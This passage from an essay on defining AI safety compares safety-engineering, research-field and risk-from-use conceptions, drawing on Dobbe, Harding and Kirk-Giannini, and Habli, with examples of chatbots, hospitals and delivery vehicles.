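The argument is convincing, and it explains why the disposition reading of the 2022 definition did not settle the case of a model file stored on a disk. But Dobbe also asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, and answers "In some ways, yes." That does not follow from the four steps, because a model that cannot be safe in isolation cannot be unsafe in isolation either. Dobbe has other reasons, mainly that these models are too complex to understand and that the people who build them are far removed from the people who know how others will use them. Those are good reasons to expect hazards, but they have to be weighed in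 each application.

The argument also applies less well to a service than to a model. A company that runs a chatbot controls its filters, user accounts, monitoring staff and rules of use. Together these form a system, though one with many uses. An assessor can investigate how the service might contribute to a particular loss, such as a poisoning that follows the chatbot's advice. The result would support a claim about that loss but not about the other harms the service could cause.

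Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, instead define AI safety as a field of research that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias and privacy therefore counts, as does work on catastrophes. They reject the idea that the field is a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude proposals to license very large models and theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. They add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for the harms that autonomous AI agents might cause.

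Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree with Dobbe less than they seem to. On their definition, a researcher who makes a language model less likely to explain how to build a bomb is doing AI safety research, even if Dobbe is right that nobody can call the resulting model safe. A field can aim to reduce harm without being able to certify that there is none. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection to engineering also has less force against Dobbe, because his idea of system safety already includes management, law and politics. Their definition is useful for deciding which research to fund and whom to consult, but a hospital cannot use it to decide whether to let a model advise its nurses.

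Habli's definition of AI safety is more helpful to the hospital because it concerns the risk from using AI. Habli takes "use" to include the software and equipment around the model, the people who work with it, and pressures such as staff shortages. An analyst can then assess one ward's use of a model without settling whether the model is safe in general. Habli considers this challenging but feasible for a model with a narrow purpose. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, because its developers often choose not to specify a purpose, and the organisations that use it often have no access to the model or its data.

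Habli also offers a positive version of the definition, "protection from" unacceptable risk instead of "freedom from" it. People provide that protection by constantly adjusting the technology and how they use it. This is close to Dietterich's view, and an assessor can examine whether the protections exist and work.

The absence of hazards is harder still to show when more kinds of harm count, because a system free of dangerous conditions would have to be unable to cause any of them. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of safety has widened. Safety science traditionally dealt with harm to health, property and the environment. Discussions of AI safety now also include systemic injustice, threats to human existence and milder effects on mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli see both benefits and costs in this change and do not judge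 whether it is an improvement overall.

If the delivery vehicle's builders replaced their pedestrian detector with a general-purpose model rented from another company, they could still assess the vehicle, because its streets, speed and brakes would be the same. They would need to know whenever the supplier changed the model, but not whether it was safe for nurses to use. Zhao and colleagues' example suggests that if the builders were only 80 per cent confident that a new version was no worse, they might need more test driving than they had needed for the old one.
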